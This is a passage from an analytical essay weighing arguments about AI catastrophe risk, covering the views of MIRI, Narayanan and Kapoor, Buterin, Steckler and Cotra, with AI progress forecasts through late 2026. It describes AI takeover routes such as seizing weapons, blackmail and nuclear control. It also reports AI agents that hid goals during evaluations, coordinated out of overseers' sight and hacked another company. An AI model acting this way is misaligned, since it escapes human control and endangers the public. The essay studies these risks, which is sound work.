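- what would probably have happened without the response, judged where possible from places that did less
- how the danger scored on the five conditions, according to people who didn't know the outcome

The expected response is the hardest of these to find, because few authors wrote it down. But without it, researchers can't tell sleepwalk bias from ordinary exaggeration. Suppose they find 100 predictions that each gave a 50 percent chance of disaster, and only 20 of the disasters happened. The forecasters expected about 30 more than occurred. If 25 of those 30 would not have happened even without a public reaction, the forecasters were mostly wrong about the dangers, and the public's reaction explains only five.

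To apply the results to AI, researchers would have to pick the past dangers that most resembled it in speed, visibility and the difficulty of cooperation. Those are some of the main points on which Barnett and his critics disagree.

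## The view that ordinary action will not be enough

Governments could regulate AI as seriously as Barnett expects and still fail to prevent a catastrophe if making superintelligence safe is hard enough. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended this view in April 2023. His MIRI article *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) gave ten reasons for expecting disaster. He argued, for example, that AI able to do science would soon far outperform human scientists, and that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Only the eighth reason, that neither AI researchers nor the wider world took the danger seriously, was about society.

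Stefan Schubert, who had described sleepwalk bias seven years earlier, pointed out on Twitter that nine of the ten reasons concerned AI and only one concerned society's response. He thought this was fine for a warning but not for a prediction, because the response would help determine whether the disaster happened. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, suspected that MIRI's argument was "almost more about sociology than computer science". As he understood it, the argument depended on people reacting too late, refusing to give up benefits and failing to cooperate. He thought many people found it overconfident because they don't believe anyone can predict society that well.

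### How little the argument assumes about society

Bensinger's *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) replies to both men. Bensinger explained that he had written mostly about AI because nobody can call a response inadequate without first knowing how hard the problem is. Readers who think alignment is easy, for example, won't be troubled that few people work on it, and those who see no need for a slowdown won't mind that governments haven't limited the size of training runs.

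Bensinger also said that his argument relied on modest assumptions rather than a detailed theory of politics. For example, he assumed that if fifty large AI companies could use a dangerous AI, at least one would. He also assumed that humanity doesn't reliably increase its efforts to match the size of a problem, especially a strange one that takes abstract reasoning to understand. Both assumptions could be true without politicians being unusually foolish.

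The assumption about fifty companies could hold even if each company were unlikely to use the dangerous AI. For illustration, if each had a 5 percent chance of using it and all decided independently, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But a law or a frightening accident could restrain all fifty companies at once, and then their number would matter much less. Whether governments could pass and enforce such a law is a question about society.

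Moskovitz raised a similar objection. Bensinger had separated deployment, which includes keeping dangerous AI out of careless hands, from society's response, while Moskovitz considered it part of that response. Bensinger accepted that the two overlap. He wrote that two people who disagree about how readily Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might disagree about whether a careful project has eight months or twelve to act. He still thought he was making strong claims about AI and weak ones about society.

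Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the same position in a conversation that Bensinger quotes. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked him how governments would respond to AI, he answered, "Why would I be expected to know that?" He was sceptical only of responses much better than any in the past, such as deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters.

Yudkowsky compares a good outcome to a winning lottery ticket or a successful Moon launch. Someone who knows nothing about a lottery shouldn't give a ticket a 50 percent chance just because it will either win or lose. Success with AI also needs many things to go right, so he and Bensinger think people need special knowledge to expect it but not to doubt it.

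The same reasoning counts against long, detailed disaster scenarios as predictions. However, completing one step of a rescue may make the others more likely. For example, a government that has signed a treaty on AI is much more likely to pay for inspectors. Bensinger concedes that NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once, so he doesn't consider this argument decisive by itself.

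*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the idea that humanity needs only one of four things to go right. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that try. The risk of destruction is about 6 percent (0.5⁴) if each has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, and about 66 percent (0.9⁴) if each has a 10 percent chance.

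This picture is closer to Bensinger's than it seems, although it looks much more hopeful. Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as a way to survive only if it protects humanity for thousands of years. They note that none of their historical examples, such as the effect of nuclear accidents on reactor building, has influenced technology for nearly that long. If a ban ends after twenty years, people face the alignment problem again.

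### A ban that buys twenty years

Bensinger was unsure whether the danger would make people panic and ban a lot of AI work. He thought a panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or even by twenty, but he would "still very much expect catastrophe" if it came in 2055 instead of 2035. He added that a panic could make things worse in some cases.

This is a strong reply to critics who think he underrates the public, because he grants them a much larger reaction than most governments have considered. But it depends on the bold technical claim that researchers would probably fail even with two extra decades. He does think that enough time could help. In his original list, he wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away.

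*The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), a longer statement of MIRI's position, explains why twenty years might not be enough. Engineers grow modern AI through training and can't directly choose or check its goals. They normally improve a system by correcting it after it fails, but a superintelligence might not let anyone do that after its first serious failure. *The Problem* says alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, so it calls for a worldwide halt until alignment is possible and argues that this could avert catastrophe.

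### Does an uncertain response make doom uncertain?

Schubert found the reply helpful but still saw a tension between being unsure about society and being fairly sure of doom. He thought many people would argue that whether AI causes doom depends on how society responds, and that nobody knows how it will respond, so doom is uncertain and its probability can't be very high.

Bensinger agreed that there was a tension. He wrote that uncertainty about society was one of his main reasons for hope, but he still thought success was unlikely because people would have to do something far beyond what they had done before.

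A simple formula shows when Schubert's argument works. Let r be the chance of a strong response, p1 the risk of catastrophe if it happens, and p0 the risk if it doesn't. The overall risk is then

P = r·p1 + (1 − r)·p0

The numbers in this table are invented. The risk without a strong response, p0, is 0.9 throughout.

| Chance of a strong response (r) | Overall risk if p1 = 0.85 | Overall risk if p1 = 0.1 |
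|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.895 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.18 |

In the middle row, a strong response is as likely as not. The overall risk is 87.5 percent if that response would barely help and 50 percent if it would nearly always work. Someone who thinks it would barely help can therefore be fairly confident of catastrophe with no idea what governments will do. In both columns the outcome depends on an uncertain response, but Schubert's conclusion follows only if the response would greatly reduce the risk. His disagreement with Bensinger is therefore mostly about p1.

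Under the formula, the effect of people now taking AI risk more seriously than in 2023 depends heavily on p1. By late 2026 MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun", and cited calls by AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. If this doubled r from 0.25 to 0.5, the overall risk would fall from 70 to 50 percent with p1 at 0.1, but by only about one percentage point with p1 at 0.85.

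People can be unsure about p1 as well. In an exchange quoted in Bensinger's list, Aryeh Englander argued to Yudkowsky that many other researchers have theories that imply a much lower risk, so anyone who gives those theories some weight should lower their own estimate. For example, someone who gives 80 percent weight to a p1 of 0.85 and 20 percent to a p1 of 0.1 should use 0.7. Yudkowsky replied that every very hard problem attracts optimists who don't see the difficulty, so their presence shows nothing. That is a good reason not to judge the risk by the number of optimists, but it doesn't justify ignoring their arguments.

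### Which response counts as strong

p1 depends on what people mean by a strong response. It would be much lower for a worldwide halt that lasts until researchers solve alignment than for a law that requires companies to test their models. But the halt is much less likely, so a low p1 tends to come with a low r.

*The Problem* gives a p0 of more than 90 percent without an aggressive policy response soon. *AI 2040: Plan A* gives its US–China deal, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even with the deal. With these estimates and a p0 of 0.9, the formula gives an overall risk of between 75 and 86 percent. This result combines two groups' estimates, so it isn't either group's forecast.

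Most of that risk comes from the low chance of a deal, so Kokotajlo's pessimism depends heavily on politics. Moskovitz suspected the same of MIRI's pessimism. Bensinger, by contrast, expects catastrophe even after surprisingly strong responses.

In late 2026 the dispute over p1 was mainly about how much a modest slowdown would achieve. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic and believes AI can be built safely, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes Amodei's follow-up essay to imply that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz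 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Evidence on how hard alignment is

Expert statements are fairly weak evidence about p1. MIRI (2026) still considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, researchers from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from the startup Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026 because "alignment is not on track". Their view is useful because they work on the problem outside MIRI, but people who start an organisation to solve a problem are bound to think it unsolved.

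Safety tests can provide better evidence, depending on how well a misaligned model can fake good behaviour. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model would always pass a certain test. If a misaligned model would also pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 47 percent. If a misaligned model would pass just 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers it to 17 percent. (These numbers are invented too.)

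Researchers can measure this by training models to have hidden goals and asking a separate team to find them. *The Problem* cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which a model hid secret instructions during evaluations. If the teams kept finding the goals even as models became better at deception, p1 should fall, but it should rise if the teams' success rate dropped with each stronger model.

*The Problem* argues that tests cannot settle whether a model would try to take over, because the model may behave differently when it has a real chance to do so. It compares such tests to watching someone play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power. This is a serious difficulty, but the argument also lets MIRI discount most of the evidence that could count against its position. The essay cites deception by current models as a reason for concern, so honest behaviour by models that are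 still poor at deception should reduce that concern at least a little.

A theory that correctly predicted how training would shape the goals of each new generation of models would be stronger evidence than good behaviour in tests alone. MIRI would still regard the step to superintelligence as untested.

The value of a ten-year delay may depend most on whether AI can do alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish that research in a decade. He thinks it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, as capable as people and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, these systems would not be trusted at first. They would be kept in guarded data centres and watched by AI systems from other companies and countries.

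Security measures that can stop an AI from escaping can't show whether its research is sound. *The Problem* rejects plans to use unaligned AI to help align superintelligence, and doubts that enough experts can recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal. Researchers could test how well experts do this by having AI systems write alignment proposals, some with deliberately hidden flaws, and counting how many flaws human reviewers catch. If reviewers missed many of them, a billion AI researchers could spend the decade producing work that nobody could safely use.

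## The view that institutions slow AI down and defenders gain too

AI might not cause a catastrophe even if people never became alarmed about it. Hospitals take years to change how they work, armies take years to replace their equipment, and a computer network's defenders can often buy the same AI as its attackers. Schubert and Barnett expect people to see the danger and respond. Other critics of catastrophe scenarios make arguments that don't depend on that response, because they think slow organisations and well-equipped defenders already block many of the pathways to catastrophe.

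Researchers can test Barnett's view by looking at what governments do after a frightening incident, but to test the argument from ordinary obstacles, they have to find out how quickly companies and armies adopt AI and who gets it first.

### Slow organisations

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI will change society slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. They distinguish three steps: inventing a new method, such as the large language model, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products. Each step has its own speed limit, so a much better model may change little outside the laboratory for years.

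Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They expected people to stay in control, with controlling AI becoming a growing part of their jobs. They thought this required neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policies, and that policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. They presented this as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. The essay could be right about what will probably happen and still give little comfort to someone worried about a 10 percent risk of a much worse outcome.

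Their position had developed by November 2026, when *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced STABL, a nonprofit research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects.

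The missing quadrant is part of a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects on the world. Company leaders who expect a century of progress within a few years take only the potential seriously. According to Kapoor and colleagues, so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the models down as the main way to keep society safe. People who want to protect existing professions and procedures take only the bottlenecks seriously. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously, and it is nearly empty.

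For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think most people fail to ask whether testing could also become faster, perhaps through computer simulation.

Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the bottlenecks that slow AI down, because these also delay benefits such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. This makes it harder to count slowness as protection, since a reform that lets hospitals adopt AI in months instead of years leaves less time to discover that a system is harmful. Besides delay, they want many kinds of defence, including alignment, and they consider resilience (society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it) the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning the models and keeping them away from dangerous people will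 be enough.

Resilience matters because slow organisations protect people from some pathways much better than from others. An insurance company that wants to use AI needs a budget, legal advice and trained staff. A thief with a stolen model does not need a company's approval, and neither does a terrorist looking for help with a pathogen, although the terrorist still has to produce it. Bureaucracy therefore slows harms from legitimate use, such as gradual disempowerment, much more than it slows misuse and unsanctioned deployment.

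### Competition could force organisations to hurry

An organisation can safely be slow to adopt AI only if its rivals are slow too, or if something protects it from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that decision-makers will face pressure to replace people with AI, and that those who resist will be displaced by those who don't. A public hospital may have no serious competitor, but armies and most companies do.

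Slow adoption by most organisations also matters less if AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. They face few of the usual obstacles, because they build the tools, employ people who understand them and don't need a customer's permission to use them. In *AI 2027*, the decisive progress happens inside one company, long before the rest of the economy catches up.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore need a separate argument about AI research. They say AI has progressed rapidly on tasks with easily checked answers, but that its performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind. When they tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence against a very fast takeoff starting in 2026, but it concerns what AI can do, not how institutions behave. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.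 If the agents began to pass, the slow pace of hospitals and insurers would do little to hold back research inside an AI company.

### Defenders with the same technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts that superhuman AI will arrive by 2027, but in July 2025 he accepted the technology in *AI 2027* for the sake of argument and asked what everyone else would do with it. Even in the scenario's pessimistic ending, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin thinks a civilisation capable of that would also have much better defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

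He applies this first to disease, because the AI in that ending kills most people with biological weapons that spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Alerting infected people immediately, so that they isolate, could cut it by a factor of three, and strengthening the immune system in the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number down to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing.

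That leaves little margin against a pathogen designed to defeat the defences. If tests failed to recognise the infection, the factor of three would be lost and the total cut would be only sixfold. A pathogen as contagious as measles would then still spread from each person to two or three others. Buterin proposes constantly monitoring the environment with equipment that can detect previously unseen genetic sequences. He also points out that the defences could deter an attack even if they couldn't save everyone. An AI that already has a powerful position would risk losing it in a failed attack, so a high chance of even partial failure could be enough to deter it.

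Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than many experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs. Once developers had one too, they could check their code before releasing it, and he expects the most important software to become very secure. He wants people to have their own AI that runs on their devices, serves their interests and warns them when extremely persuasive AI tries to manipulate them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. He doubts that everyone could have such protection on *AI 2027*'s schedule, but thinks that politicians, civil servants and key programmers could.

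All this works only under three conditions, which Buterin sets out himself:

- The leading AI doesn't control all the local authorities in charge of physical security.
- It can't disable every country's or city's defences at once by hacking them.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy from one supplier or develop some of their own technology.

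Timing is the most serious problem for Buterin's argument. An attacker can use a weapon as soon as it is ready, but air filters protect few people until builders have installed them in most schools, offices and trains. Similarly, a software fix doesn't protect a power station until its operators install it. Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline, and says his argument becomes stronger the longer AI takes to develop. This is one reason he supports slowing AI down, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

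Buterin's argument and that of Kapoor and colleagues are a stronger objection to *AI 2027* together than either is alone, even though they seem to contradict each other. Buterin needs organisations to install defences quickly, while Kapoor and colleagues expect organisations to be slow. But if new technology spreads slowly, an AI can't cover the countryside with factories by 2030, and if it spreads quickly, defenders should have it as well.

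*AI 2027* avoids this objection by having one project advance so quickly that a two-month delay leaves a rival years behind in ability. Later the American and Chinese AI systems cooperate against people, which leaves nobody with a comparable AI to defend them. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He wants governments to prevent such a lead by spreading AI more widely, and he considers a race to build a single dominant AI dangerous even if its builders mean well. His disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore mostly about the size of the lead, which matters more than the quality of defences such as air filters.

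### Three ways to defeat an army

Jake Steckler (2026) writes *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* as a former commander of a US Army attack helicopter company. He takes escaped AI agents and AI hacking seriously, but doubts that they are early signs of a future in which AI overthrows governments by force. An AI that wanted to overthrow a government could take over existing weapons, build its own, persuade armed forces not to fight, or combine these methods.

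Taking over existing weapons would be hard because most are not networked computers. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its tanks, ships and aircraft are generally under guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with control of the entire internet and power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

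An AI could control such a force only after the military had replaced much of its equipment, and militaries are slow to do that. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns had made mounted cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

An AI that built its own weapons would need factories, raw materials and either robots or cooperative people. To manage without people altogether, it would have to be self-sufficient, which Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, defines in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as having enough mines, chip factories and robots to maintain and expand itself if every human died. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that just moving the materials for a machine civilisation around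 the world would take a long time, and that people would notice the preparations for a global attack.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by an AI with no industrial base, but they apply less to an AI that already has customers and human employees. Such an AI could seize power without being self-sufficient, as long as people kept working for it. A government might also order the weapons, and taking control of that arsenal would be much easier than building one in secret.

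To persuade armed forces not to fight, an AI might blackmail a president or gain control of something as dangerous as America's nuclear weapons. Even if a leader gave in, the people below would have to obey the order to stand down. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* criticizes writers on AI takeover for seldom examining whether an AI could manipulate large groups of people. Deceiving one official is much easier than getting thousands of officers to accept a surrender they don't understand. A credible nuclear threat could remove the need to deceive the officers, but the AI would first have to get control of the weapons.

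### When armies come to depend on AI

Steckler's argument is strongest for armies as they are now. His critics expect armies to change because their rivals do. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence could make war too fast for human thought. An army that waited for an officer to approve every decision might then lose to one that didn't.

The evidence on how quickly militaries are adopting AI is mixed. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in 2025 an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base was already working on courses of action, the alternative plans that military staff prepare for a commander. But *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) reports little sign of a revolution in office work at the Pentagon. Both accounts can be true, because a trial at one base can move much faster than the whole institution.

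War can also speed up adoption. Within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year. This counts against the idea that armies always need decades to change. But human pilots flew most of those drones, which supports Steckler's point about control.

The risk of a takeover depends on how many people an order has to pass through. Torges (2026) points out in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that soldiers today can question a strange order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. The US Air Force is developing drones that will fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from it, replacing human pilots who could have refused. A larger drone might later direct a whole swarm, which would remove more people from the chain of command. At the extreme, a hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI could control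 the entire force by controlling the top of the chain.

This outcome can come about without any government choosing it, because each new system may be cheaper or more reliable. Once a rival has automated its forces, Torges writes, matching them "can become a forced move". But commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons to an AI or anyone else, so Torges expects them to accept some safeguards that nuclear forces already use, such as authenticating orders and limiting how much of the force any one system can reach. He is less hopeful about rules that require a second person to approve an attack, because those also restrict the commander.

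The strongest reply to Steckler is that an AI might never have to fight the army. Cotra (2026) wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* after helping to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company. In a passage that Steckler quotes, she describes companies handing more and more work to AI agents until a rogue group of agents controls an AI company's operations and the development of its future systems. By then, she writes, governments and militaries may fully depend on those systems, "making it possible to seize hard power".

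In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains why people and governments might become so dependent on AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. They will use it to fix software, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop hostile drones. Eventually every military could depend on AI to defend itself against the others. If one company gained a large lead, even a government that distrusted the company's AI might have nothing else good enough to guard against it.

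This argument also counts against Buterin, because the defences he recommends are the systems that Cotra worries about. He would answer that they should come from many sources and run locally. Cotra doubts that variety would be enough, since companies train their models in broadly similar ways, and misaligned systems on opposing sides might cooperate. She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that the companies comply. Requiring them to sell these models would help Buterin's defenders, because a company could no longer keep its best model to itself.

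Steckler could fairly reply that Cotra's path still requires militaries to depend fully on AI, which he thinks they won't do. But they could come to depend on it through ordinary purchases over many years. And if people lost power gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, nobody would need to seize it by force, so Steckler's tanks and helicopters would make no difference.

### Whether the obstacles would fail together

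Steckler admits that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles. He thinks a takeover is improbable because of the "compounding unlikelihood" of the many things that would have to happen. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes a similar argument about a single story, finding each later passage less likely than the one before.

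Multiplying the chances in this way works only if the obstacles are reasonably independent. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI has to overcome five obstacles and has a 20 percent chance with each. If they are independent, its chance of overcoming all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an arms race in which governments simultaneously hand over weapons, build automated factories and relax their checks. If the race happens, the AI has an 80 percent chance of overcoming each obstacle. If it doesn't, the AI has about a 13 percent chance, so its average chance for each obstacle is still 20 percent.

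| Situation | Chance of overcoming each obstacle | Chance of overcoming all five |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles fully independent | 20% | 0.03% |
| No arms race (90% likely) | 13% | 0.004% |
| Arms race (10% likely) | 80% | 33% |
| Average with and without the race | 20% | 3.3% |

The risk is about a hundred times higher than if the obstacles were independent, even though no obstacle is weaker on average. Someone who examined them one at a time would miss the difference.

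An arms race is only one possible common cause. If the same model planned operations, checked the plans and watched for intruders, one hidden flaw could undermine all three functions. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of a similar problem among human commanders. Those who defer to AI stop using their own judgment, and if they all rely on similar models, nobody is left to notice what those models miss. Adding human reviewers would then help much less than if each reviewer judged independently.

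Connections between obstacles can also support Steckler's argument. If officers discovered one attempted takeover, they could disconnect other systems and question orders more carefully, which would make every remaining step harder. Steckler relies partly on this kind of reaction when he says the world will become more alert to AI risks during the years a military transformation would take. But this claim is about how people react to danger, so it is open to the same doubts as Barnett's.

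Steckler also has to allow for several routes to power, whose chances partly add up because an AI needs only one of them to work. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, considers several routes to a different danger, people using obedient AI to seize power. Assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers want, he puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of the future at about 23 percent. Routes that involve just the leader of an AI company make up only about 8 percentage points of this, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. A misaligned AI acting through a company would face the same obstacle, unless the government already relied on that AI to tell it what the company was doing.

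Steckler's conclusion looks sound for the next few years, at least for a takeover by force. Guarded bases, offline equipment and a lack of factories are separate physical obstacles, and a single software flaw can't remove them all. His argument is much weaker over several decades, because automating the armed forces would gradually remove many of these obstacles together. That risk would be better measured by how much of an army's force can act on an order without anyone being able to refuse it than by how many AI systems the army owns.

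## How much time there will be to react

A response to a dangerous AI system works only if it is faster than the danger:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time from the first clear sign to irreversible harm

The first clear sign is the earliest evidence that would convince a competent manager or official who saw it. It might sit in a log file for weeks before anyone reads it, and those weeks count as time to notice. Deciding ends when someone with enough power chooses a response. Acting ends when the response takes effect, for instance when the last copy of a model stops running. Harm is irreversible once no response could undo it, which can happen long before anyone is hurt.

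In the race ending of *AI 2027*, about three months pass between the first suspicions about Agent-4 and people's probable last chance to regain control, so people have to notice the problem, decide what to do and act within that time. Barnett expects AI to improve noticeably over years, so he in effect assumes that people will have years to react.

Noticing a warning sign can take all the time available to react. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes how OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, which the company detected only after its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Deciding how to respond, however, may take hardly any time if a law already specifies what a regulator must do when the sign appears.

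### How fast AI is improving

In March 2024, the best AI models could complete software tasks that would take a person about 4 minutes, with a success rate of around 50 percent. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate, according to METR findings cited by the Government Office for Science. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling about every three months. At that pace, the task length would double eight times in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law. The office cautions that the figures cover one kind of task at partial reliability, and that AI may be much less able to work on its own in other areas.

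Figures from inside AI companies cover messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

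These are large gains in seven months, but a research project consists of many such tasks, and somebody still has to find and repair the failures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, therefore looks at the length of task that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating METR's benchmark gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the figure at Google, which would put the real figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. He has hardly any data from Anthropic, which may be ahead, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible as assigned. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

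AI is also weaker at deciding what to research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies have improved AI most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer during training. This kind of training is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good.

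### Signs that progress is speeding up

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the record of loss for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 of these models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would repeat the improvement of the previous four years in about seven months.

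That rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power at once. This would produce a sudden drop in loss even if AI had done none of the research, and the drop would slow once OpenAI had caught up.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Loss could now exaggerate the acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break in trend. To explain the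 mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

The best evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

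### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Views on AI's future pace still differed widely in late 2026. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project expected companies to build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. By November, its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Naam thinks such forecasts rely on misleading benchmarks. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. The Government Office for Science describes five scenarios for 2030, without giving likelihoods, and AI progress slows in two of them.

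These forecasts mostly predict when powerful AI will arrive, but the inequality depends on how quickly that AI becomes uncontrollable after the first clear sign. A takeoff that starts as late as 2040 gives institutions more time to prepare, but if it is fast, they still have less time to respond. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two.

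Their dates for the start of takeoff have moved back and forth since they published *AI 2027*:

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 the most likely year, with the authors' medians from 2028 to 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2030s (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), with a similar shift for Lifland |
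| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases its April revision partly on faster growth in the task lengths METR measures. The model Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He now thought AI could automate coding once it could reliably do tasks that take a person one year, rather than three years as he had previously thought.

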